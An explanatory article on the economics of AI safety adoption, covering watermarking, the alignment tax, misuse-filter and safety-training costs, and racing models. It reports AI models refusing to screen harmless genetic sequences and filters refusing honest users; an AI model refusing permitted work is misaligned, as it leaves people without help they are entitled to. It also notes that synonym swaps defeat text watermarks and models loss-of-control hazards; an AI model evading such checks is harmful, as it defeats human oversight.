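# Incentives for AI Developers and Deployers to Adopt Safety Measures

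## What it means to adopt a safety measure, and who decides

Incentives for AI safety are the reasons companies have to spend money or time, or give up performance, to make their AI systems less likely to do harm. Computer scientists invent protective methods and measure how well they work, but whether companies will use them is more a question for economics and policy. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a mathematical study of companies that sell and buy AI models, Tsoy (2026) observes that researchers have paid less attention to this question than to the methods themselves. The question matters because even a method that works tolerably well protects nobody if no company uses it.

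Text watermarking was in this position for several years. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that is too faint for a reader to notice but that software can detect. It could help a teacher tell whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* excerpts an August 2024 Wall Street Journal article, which reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been debating such a tool internally for roughly two years and had had it ready for about one. One person told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button."

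OpenAI initially decided against watermarking ChatGPT text. A company survey had found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less with a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would begin watermarking within weeks, by default only in the European Union. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the watermark as a response to that law. The timing and the EU-only default are both consistent with this explanation. OpenAI also says it limited the rollout because it wants to learn from real use first, which may well be true but would not by itself explain the choice of Europe.

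### Measures, and who controls them

A safety measure is anything a company does to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Some writers call it a safety control. The definition is deliberately wide and covers both software and decisions, such as waiting three months before releasing a model.

Developers and deployers make these decisions. A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer is a company or public body that uses a developer's model in its own product or work. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency is the deployer, and the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers its own model to the public as ChatGPT.

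Some safety measures are available only to the developer, because a deployer receives the finished model. The developer can filter the training data, for instance by removing virology papers so that the model learns less about dangerous biology. The developer also decides how long to test a model before release and whether to hold it back if the tests go badly.

The deployer controls the setting in which an AI system is used. A hospital, for example, can require a doctor to approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it, which a developer can't enforce from a distance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, describes this kind of human oversight as essential in some safety-critical uses, but limited by people's tendency to trust the machine and by how quickly they can make decisions.

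Other measures need both companies. The developer can see patterns of misuse across many customers and close an account, while the deployer knows who its own users are. Monitoring therefore works best when the deployer reports to the developer. Watermarking also needs both when a model runs inside another company's product. OpenAI offers its watermark for some models to businesses that use its API, the interface by which other companies' software calls a model, but leaves it off by default. Text from the travel agency's chatbot would carry a mark only if OpenAI had built the watermark and the agency had turned it on.

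### Four stages that are easy to confuse

People say that a company "has" a safety measure in at least four different situations.

1. The company has announced it. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a statement of support for the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, includes a promise to extend its marking work to text.
2. The company has built it. By the time of the Wall Street Journal's article, OpenAI's text watermark had been at this stage for about a year, and no ChatGPT user's text carried it.
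3. The measure is in use. Anthropic, a rival developer, marks text from supported versions of its Claude models worldwide. Search Engine Journal gives Anthropic's explanation, which is that it does not yet have a durable way to confine the mark to one region.
4. The company keeps the measure in use when it costs something. Suppose that Anthropic's customers in Toronto start leaving for OpenAI, whose text carries no mark there by default. If Anthropic leaves its watermark on and accepts the loss, the measure has reached this stage. (The example is hypothetical.)

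Adoption, in the sense that matters for safety, means the third and fourth stages together: putting a measure into real use and keeping it there when it becomes costly. A company can earn immediate praise for an announcement at little expense. Most of the expense comes later, so a company may sincerely announce a measure and then find reasons not to switch it on.

### Incentives and external harm

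An incentive is any consequence that makes a choice more or less attractive to whoever is making it. The incentives for and against safety measures come from four sources, at least three of which applied to OpenAI's watermark.

Financial incentives are gains and losses of money through ordinary business, such as sales, running costs and insurance premiums. The possible loss of business from users who said they would use ChatGPT less was a financial incentive against the watermark, although survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour. Social incentives are approval and disapproval from the public, other companies or a company's own staff. In this case, public approval favoured the watermark. Willison (2024), in the blog entry *4th August 2024*, quotes the same Wall Street Journal article's account of a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide favoured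 an AI detection tool by four to one.

Legal incentives are duties that a court or regulator can enforce. Breaking the EU's marking rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is greater, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

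Political incentives come from the favour or displeasure of whoever governs, and they can change with an election. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. The requirement ended when a new administration took over. The order had legal force while it lasted, so the line between legal and political incentives is blurry. But a company deciding whether to build a costly reporting system would want to know how long the requirement was likely to last.

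In the two surveys, support for a detection tool came from the general public, while the people who said a watermark would make them use ChatGPT less were OpenAI's own users. ChatGPT makes extra work for a teacher who spends her weekend trying to work out which essays are genuine, and OpenAI does not compensate her for it.

Her lost weekend is a small external harm, meaning harm that falls on people other than the company whose decision caused it and that the company does not pay for. Bengio and colleagues give a more serious example: fake intimate images that people make with AI systems without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the product's price. External harm can also fall on competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry,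 much as a single nuclear accident can turn the public against every reactor, and that developers will therefore take much less care than would be efficient. This prediction rests on standard economic reasoning rather than measurement.

### The adoption decision as an inequality

Put in words, a company adopts a safety measure when the measure costs less than the loss the company avoids for itself, plus whatever customers, insurers, courts, governments and staff add. In symbols:

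*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *B* + *R*

*C* is the yearly cost of the measure. The yearly chance of an accident is *p*₀ without the measure and *p*₁ with it. *B* is the part of the damage that the company would bear in any case, such as repairs and interrupted business. *R* is the yearly value to the company of how other people respond to the measure, including extra sales, a lower insurance premium, lower expected damages and fines, and employees who stay. *R* can be negative. If OpenAI believed its survey, it expected customers' reactions to the watermark to lower *R*.

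For society as a whole, the measure is worth having if *C* is less than (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*, where *H* is all the harm the accident would do, whoever suffers it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two tests can differ. A measure costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $10 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $1 billion and the other $9 billion would be external.

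- Society gains 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year on average. That is well above the $30 million cost, so the measure is worth having.
- The company gains 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year. That is below the cost, so with nothing added from outside (*R* = 0) the company does not adopt it.

The company is $20 million a year short, and a well-designed incentive has to close that gap. The managers calculated correctly but counted only the losses that fall on the company, so nobody in the example is reckless or ignorant.

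The same thing happens at any cost between $10 million and $100 million. Below $10 million the company adopts the measure unprompted. Above $100 million nobody should want it, so an unused measure is not always evidence that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's watermark is a debatable case, because someone could oppose it for reasons besides its effect on subscriptions. Search Engine Journal reports that in the company's tests, the detector found the mark in about 95% of 400-token passages (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a separate test, swapping a quarter of the words for synonyms lowered the detection rate from about 92% to 17%, so a student willing to edit could often escape detection. The detector's target rate of false alarms was 1%, which would mean about 100 wrongly flagged essays in every 10,000 honest ones.

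### What is known about market failure and voluntary measures

Economists call it a market failure when companies each pursuing their own profit leave society worse off than it could be. Bengio and colleagues describe AI safety in these terms, but they say only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between the protection companies have reason to provide and the level that would be best for everyone. They say the mismatch grows when harm is spread thinly over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. Each of these makes *B* and *R* smaller in the inequality while *H* stays the same.

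They also note that a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. They add that it remains unclear how well existing liability law (the rules on who must compensate whom) fits AI systems, partly because a developer, a deployer and a user may share responsibility for a single accident.

Companies adopt some safety measures without being legally required to. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a developer plans to handle serious risks from its most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues find "limited evidence" on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that leading developers have voluntarily adopted. They cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found uneven fulfilment. Outsiders have made few assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, they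 note, because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. How to encourage or enforce adoption is among the open questions they list. This doesn't show that voluntary measures fail, but it does mean that a count of published frameworks mostly measures the first of the four stages.

### Two limits of the inequality

The inequality treats a company as a single decision-maker, but OpenAI's roughly two years of internal debate over its watermark suggest that people within a company can weigh the same measure differently. An executive responsible for user numbers will focus on the 30%, while a colleague responsible for limiting misuse will focus on the teachers, and the outcome can depend on which of them has the final say. Bengio and colleagues note that leadership commitment and internal incentives shape how a company's risk policies operate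 in practice. Two companies with identical costs and risks may therefore decide differently, so the inequality describes the pressure on decision-makers better than it predicts what a particular board will do.

It also assumes that somebody knows the probabilities. For AI, by and large, nobody does. Researchers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a given harmful behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues note that frontier safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. The illustrative example is very sensitive to this. Keep the $30 million cost and the same two harm figures, let the measure halve the risk each time, and change only the starting probability:

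| Yearly chance of an accident, without and with the measure | Society's yearly gain | Company's yearly gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.1% | $10 million | $1 million | Not worth having |
| 2% and 1% | $100 million | $10 million | Worth having, not adopted |
| 20% and 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | Company adopts it unprompted |

Two reasonable people could disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of an accident that has never happened, and that difference is enough to move the measure from one row to the next. A manager who would rather not pay for the measure can choose the low estimate in good faith.

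Some developers deal with the lack of an agreed probability of disaster by making if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a particular safeguard if a model reaches a particular level of dangerous ability. In 2025, several of them applied stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, in some cases because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had reached such a level. The commitments were largely voluntary, though, and a developer can still rewrite its promise if it finds a safeguard too expensive.

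## What a safety measure costs the company that adopts it

The cost of a safeguard, *C* in the inequality, includes more than the money spent building it. A filter on a chatbot uses computing power with every answer, and it can turn away an honest customer, who then buys from someone else. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, in performance, money or time, of a safe system compared with a less safe one. It is called that because much of it arises in aligning a model, which means training it to do what people intend and to avoid doing harm.

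In an entry for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes of the alignment tax. If the tax is zero, a company loses nothing by aligning its system, so it has no reason to release an unaligned one. At the other extreme, alignment destroys everything useful about the system, and the company must choose between an unaligned product and no product. They expect real systems to fall somewhere in between.

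People argued about the size of the tax before anyone had measured it. In *Aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky (2017) predicted that a careful project to build a very advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. So a two-year project would take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve. He based this on other kinds of engineering, such as NASA's nearly bug-free software, which for some projects cost 100 times the usual amount per line. The 50% is an educated guess, since he had no AI project of this kind to time. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) made part of the question testable by comparing the same language models' scores with and without an alignment measure.

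Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes paying the alignment tax from reducing it, as markovial and Dakara report. Companies and governments pay the tax when they accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Researchers reduce it when they find a cheaper way to make the same system safe. If a filter adds 20% to a developer's computing bill, a law requiring the filter makes the developer pay the tax. An engineer who cuts the added cost to 1% may make the law unnecessary.

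### Performance, development and time

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay he wrote while at OpenAI, Leike divides the alignment tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. The same nominal tax can be trivial for one company and ruinous for another, for reasons that differ between the three types.

A performance tax is a loss of quality: the aligned model does some task worse than the unaligned model would. Leike suggests pricing the loss by asking how much extra computing would make up for it. Suppose the aligned model matches the old score only if it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one. Computing costs double, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of tasks, it writes three extra answers on one task in ten, and the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case because he also counts the first answer, which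 the company would have paid for anyway.)

A loss of quality hurts a company most when its customers notice it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to block help with weapons. Its rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A travel agency would hardly notice this filter on its chatbot, because its customers don't ask about chemistry. A company selling a research assistant to industrial chemists would get many legitimate questions close to what the filter blocks. If the filter wrongly blocked one in twenty of them (an invented figure), some of the chemists would look for another supplier.

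The tax a developer can bear also depends on how easily its customers can leave. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for models that businesses use through an API, because switching suppliers is so easy. He mentions DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with tighter restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, both of which became more widely used. The products differed in other ways too, and he calls this only a correlation.

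Development taxes are the money and labour that go into making a model safe, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate its answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. He says most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model, which makes it a greater burden for small developers. In a hypothetical example, $10 million of safety work would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $20 million one.

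A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a trained model and having one that is safe enough to release. According to Leike, the alignment work took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and this later fell to about three because the company could reuse much of the data and code. His figures are several years old and cover training and human evaluation. The days that developers now spend testing a finished model for dangerous abilities are much less well documented.

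Suppose that such tests take 30 days and cost a developer $30 million in sales. A developer with $5 billion in the bank can absorb this. A start-up with $40 million left, which had counted on those sales to pay its staff, would come out of the same month with $10 million. (Both would lose more if a rival used the month to win over their customers.)

### What misuse filters cost

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed cost figures, covering two generations of its filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It measured the figures itself, partly on customer traffic that outsiders can't inspect.

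The filter that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 adds two language models to the main one. One screens the user's question, and the other screens the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. Running them added 23.7% to the computing cost of producing answers. On real traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both costs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, although their first change made the filter more expensive. They replaced the pair of filters with a single one that reads the question and the answer together, which cost about 50% more to run. Next they screened all traffic with a cheaper check and sent only about 10% of it on to a more expensive one. The first check can be overly sensitive, because a false alarm there leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Finally, they built a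 first check that costs almost nothing to run because it reuses calculations the main model has already made.

| Design of the filter | Running cost compared with the row above | Approximate addition to the cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| One filter for questions, one for answers | – | 23.7% |
| Single filter reading both together | 1.5 times as much | 36% |
| Cheap check first, expensive check if needed | 5.4 times less | 7% |
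| First check reuses the model's own calculations | 8 times less | 0.8% |

Only the top figure in the last column is Anthropic's. The others come from multiplying the ratios, and they are rough because the researchers changed the underlying models along the way. The bottom row is still close to the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and the company reports that the cheaper filter also protects better.

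The share of requests the filter flagged fell to 0.05%, or 500 in every million. Cunningham and colleagues measured this in a shadow deployment, running the filter on live traffic without letting it block anything. Some of the flagged requests may have deserved blocking, so the number of honest users affected could be lower.

Sharma and colleagues presented the original filter's drawbacks, 23.7% and 0.38%, as compatible with practical use. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that filter, wrote that the same drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. A company can evidently change its view of which drawbacks are acceptable once it has a less burdensome option.

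A safeguard can also affect some customers much more than an average over all traffic would indicate. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models as screeners of genetic sequences, a job that requires examining possibly dangerous material. Out of 100 harmless sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The counts don't show which safeguard caused the refusals, so they don't measure the effect of Anthropic's filter. But a biosecurity company choosing a model would care far more about 37 refusals in 100 than about a rate of 0.05% among the general public.

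Better hardware may make separate screening models cheaper to run. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured a small language model of the kind that can screen questions and answers for a larger one. Running it on an NVIDIA B300 chip took 391 to 1,120 times as much energy as the arithmetic alone required, depending on how many users shared the chip. They have a commercial interest in this comparison because their start-up is designing a specialised chip for such models. Their chip has not been manufactured yet.

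### What safety training costs

Unlike a filter, which leaves the main model unchanged, safety training changes the model itself and can damage abilities unrelated to safety. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Safety Tax*, using s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons step by step before it answers. They trained it further on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. In one version of the experiment, each example contained a short, fixed line of reasoning and a flat refusal. In the other, the examples contained long reasoning. The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 harmful questions and three mathematics and science tests.

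| Safety training | Harmful answers | Average score on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Examples with long reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Short, flat refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |

Training on eight high-end chips took about 10 minutes with the short examples and 15 with the long ones. Using the short examples cut the model's test scores nearly in half, but a company that looked only at its development budget would think the measure was almost free.

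Results varied widely between models. With the long examples, a second model lost about one point on GPQA, but the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but they tested a simplified process in which safety training comes last and nothing protects the model's other skills. Commercial developers can do better. Leike recalls that OpenAI saw InstructGPT get worse at translation and at answering questions, and that mixing some of the original training text back in mostly fixed it. Later attempts to reduce such losses include freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews some of these attempts. The Georgia Tech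 numbers are therefore better evidence of how much crude safety training can weaken a model's other skills than of how much loss a careful developer has to accept.

### Measures that pay for themselves

Safety training sometimes improves a model's scores. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, and counts it as zero if the score stays level or rises. Other writers allow negative values. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses the phrase in its title to describe an AI system whose safety properties make it more capable. A closely related term, alignment windfall, describes a safety investment that also raises the company's profits soon, say within a year.

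The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make models less harmful, and it also made them much more useful. Leike reports that on prompts from OpenAI's users, human judges on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The smaller model is also far cheaper to run, and after these results large developers needed little persuasion to adopt RLHF.

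Askell and colleagues found that a simpler measure, a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, could improve performance. On one set of tests, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On another test, using the Lambada dataset, the prompt slightly reduced performance at every model size. Even RLHF reduces performance on some tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which it made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. A measure can therefore improve a model overall but make it less useful to a translation company.

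A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objects that the people who rate answers in RLHF reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. The commenter doubts that the model would become less capable if they rewarded only helpfulness, and suspects it would become more capable, since users often complain about refusals. The essay's reply is that some techniques invented for safety may improve capability so much that even a greedy company has to adopt them. This is a fair defence of the technique, but a developer that rewards only helpfulness has also adopted RLHF, without the part that protects other people.

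A company may pass over a profitable safety measure because its engineers could earn it more on other work. If $1 million spent on safety brings in $1.2 million, and the same engineers could bring in $2 million by making the model faster, a company short of engineers will probably assign them to speed.

### The argument that safety sells itself

If safety measures raised profits often enough, nobody would need to design incentives for them. The company AE Studio comes close to this position in its essay *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. It argues that models which reliably do what developers and users want "are simply better products", and that alignment could become the competitive choice.

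1. Safer AI systems are more reliable.
2. Buyers will pay more for a reliable system.
3. What they pay exceeds what the safety measure costs.
4. Companies do what is profitable.
5. Therefore companies will adopt safety measures without anyone making them.

One essay that compares alignment to solar power concedes that not every alignment technique will be profitable. It notes that the price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, but it also credits policy support for making clean energy cheap. It asks governments to offer grants and computing credits to companies that adopt good alignment methods, evidently in the expectation that some measures will need government support.

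In the first step, "safer" describes only some safety measures. A reliable system does what its user wants. If the user is a fraudster, a more reliable system does more damage, and protecting the victims takes a measure that makes the system refuse. Even with honest users, much depends on who would have suffered the harm.

A hypothetical developer sells an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on its own, to 1,000 businesses. It is considering two safety measures, and all the numbers here are invented. The first makes the agent save a copy of a customer's files before deleting anything. It costs the developer $2 million a year and saves customers $5 million a year in lost work, an average of $5,000 each. If customers understand the feature and can tell that it works, the developer can raise its yearly price by $3,000 and the average customer is still $2,000 better off.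 The increase brings in $3 million a year, so the developer gains $1 million after paying for the feature.

The second measure limits how much traffic the agent can send to other people's websites while it tests its software. Without the limit, agents occasionally overwhelm a site, and a charity loses a day of donations. Like the backup, the limit costs $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm, but the harm falls on strangers. Customers gain nothing from it, and some find that their tests run more slowly. They won't pay $3,000 more for it, or even $30 more unless they feel strongly about charities. In the inequality, *R* is $3 million for the backup and zero or less for the traffic limit. The developer therefore adopts the backup but not the limit, although society gains the same amount from each.

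A company may still adopt a measure of the second type for reasons other than customer demand. Anthropic's weapons filter mostly protects people who will never be its customers, and Sharma and colleagues say they did the work under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The filter is an exception to the prediction that companies ignore risks to people who aren't their customers. It doesn't support the argument that customer demand will lead companies to adopt safety measures, because buyers' willingness to pay for reliability doesn't explain it.

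A defender of the argument can reply that the businesses using the agent do care about the charity if it can sue them. If courts make them pay for half of the harm, each business expects to lose $2,500 a year. Together they would then pay up to $2.5 million for the traffic limit, which is enough to cover its cost. A deployer with a cautious legal department might insist on the limit before signing the contract.

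The reply is correct, but it depends heavily on how often victims recover their losses. In this example, the measure pays for itself only if deployers expect to bear at least 40% of the harm. If victims recover 10% of it, the businesses would pay no more than $500,000 between them, and the developer would leave the limit out. To recover its losses, the charity would have to find out whose agent brought down its site, then decide whether one day's lost donations justified a lawyer's fee.

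## Competition and shared risk

The risk of losing customers to a faster rival lowers *R* in the inequality. A measure that a company would pay for if it had no competitors can therefore be too expensive in a race.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and study mathematically why the two men don't slow down if both would rather do so.

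### The racing argument

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each AI developer decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the value of arriving first weakens its reasons to be careful. The argument in its general form is:

1. The first company to build a much more capable AI system will gain a great deal.
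2. Safety measures slow a company down.
3. A catastrophe would hurt every company, whichever of them caused it.
4. So a company that speeds up keeps the whole advantage for itself but bears only part of the added risk.
5. Therefore each company adopts fewer safety measures than the companies would choose if they decided together.

The essay *The AGI Windfall Mirage* disputes the first premise. It cites a stock market filing by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, that puts the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. Because the global market for IT and software is only $5–6 trillion, the essay infers that SpaceX is counting on AI to replace the wages of office workers. It argues that the first developer to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most mental work at least as well as people, will never collect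 such a windfall. This may be right, but a company that wrongly expects a huge prize will race just as hard as one that is correct, so the filing is, if anything, evidence for the racing argument.

The second premise is false for some safety measures. Anthropic's newer weapons filter adds about 1% to running costs, and RLHF made models more useful. Competition gives a company no reason to avoid measures like these. The argument does apply to measures that take time or scarce computing power, especially long tests and delayed releases.

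The third premise holds for a disaster that destroys the whole industry, but not for the everyday harm AI systems do. When a coding agent overwhelms a charity's website, rival developers lose nothing. Deciding together would give developers little more reason to prevent this harm, so a common rule the industry designed for its own benefit would not help the charity.

The last step is the most disputed. It assumes that a company takes its rivals' speed as given, but rivals may respond to what the company does.

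### When waiting is the best reply

Suppose two companies each have a new model ready, and each can release it now or wait six months for safety work. If both rush or both wait, each earns $10 billion. If only one rushes, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $6 billion. A disaster would wipe out both companies' earnings, and the chance of one is 5% if both wait. The table shows what each company can expect to earn, in billions of dollars, under three assumptions about the danger of rushing. All the numbers are invented.

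| Chance of disaster if one rushes / both rush | Rival waits: earnings from waiting / rushing | Rival rushes: earnings from waiting / rushing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 35% | 9.5 / 11.2 | 4.8 / 6.5 | Both rush |
| 40% / 50% | 9.5 / 8.4 | 3.6 / 5.0 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 40% / 70% | 9.5 / 8.4 | 3.6 / 3.0 | Both wait |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, but if both rush, they end up with $6.5 billion each when they could have had $9.5 billion each by both waiting. In the middle row, a company does best by waiting if it trusts its rival to wait too. The obstacle there is a lack of trust, which is easier to solve than a conflict of interest.

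*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises a common defence of racing as the argument that if we don't build it, then they will. In the top and middle rows, this is a good reason to rush, provided the rival will rush. In the bottom row it isn't, because a second company rushing makes disaster so much more likely that a company does better by staying out, even though it then loses the race.

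*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three outcomes in a more realistic model. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research raises a threshold at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

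The outcome depends on three quantities. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed, *α* the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the disaster rate that racing companies face is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing from an even start breaks down. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last and unconditional racing can't. Between the two, both are possible. With *g* = ½, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. (The rate in question is an average that allows for the danger growing as the companies pull further ahead of safety.)

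In one of their examples, the disaster rate is 0.9, which is in the middle range. A company with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing on. Slowing down would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5%, but the leader still races. It would slow down if it could expect its rival to start pacing after drawing level.

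Each company's view of its rival's progress therefore matters a great deal. A developer can use a new AI model internally for some time before releasing it. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each company see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. At intermediate risk, pacing then survives only if the lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes.

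Other models give different answers on whether greater risk makes competitors more careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries rather than companies, finds that pausing becomes a country's best response above some level of risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that higher risk does not deter the race and widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy early even though they expect it to leave them worse off.

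Much of this disagreement is about what a company gains by stopping. If its rival will carry on and cause the same disaster anyway, a company that stops gives up its chance of winning and is no safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, companies race for AGI even though they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This reasoning fails if stopping leads the rival to stop. The three researchers also find that a company that can convincingly commit to going slower should expect its competitors to slow down too.

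### Gan's model of three developers

None of these models gives a speed in months. In the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan quantifies the race and tries to separate its causes. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate the engineering of other AI systems and ends when an AI system surpasses human scientists in every field.

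Three developers each divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research, and safety research. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research and 5% to safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the share for capability research lengthens the period only from 18 to 22.1 months, because computing power doubles every six months and a developer that slows down has more of it at each later stage.

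The hazard is the monthly chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. It comes both from having a powerful model in use and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. A year of research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay gives safety research time to work, but it also leaves everyone exposed to the hazard for longer. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of delay usually outweighs the harm from longer exposure.

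The three developers compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of the period, and share the other half equally. Arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning, from 33% when all three are level to 55% when it is one year ahead of two level rivals. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the prize and all three developers' shares of the other half.

Suppose one developer considers finishing a month later to reduce the hazard. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money arrives later and another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse, for a total of 2.75%. A catastrophe would ruin three companies, but the developer counts only its own third of the loss. It therefore accepts the delay only if the extra month reduces the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

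If a rule sets the same research share for everyone, the odds don't change and the full loss counts. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by as little as 0.25%. Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the two causes were at work.

| Situation | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
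|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest for the prize, but each developer counts all the harm its research risks | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each developer counts a third of the harm | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months under racing and 69 months under the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing and 6% under the common rule. This gap of 69 percentage points has two causes: the contest between developers, and the fact that they count only a third of the harm. The share due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the developers already count all the harm, removing the contest lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply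 each other. Counting only a third of the harm triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

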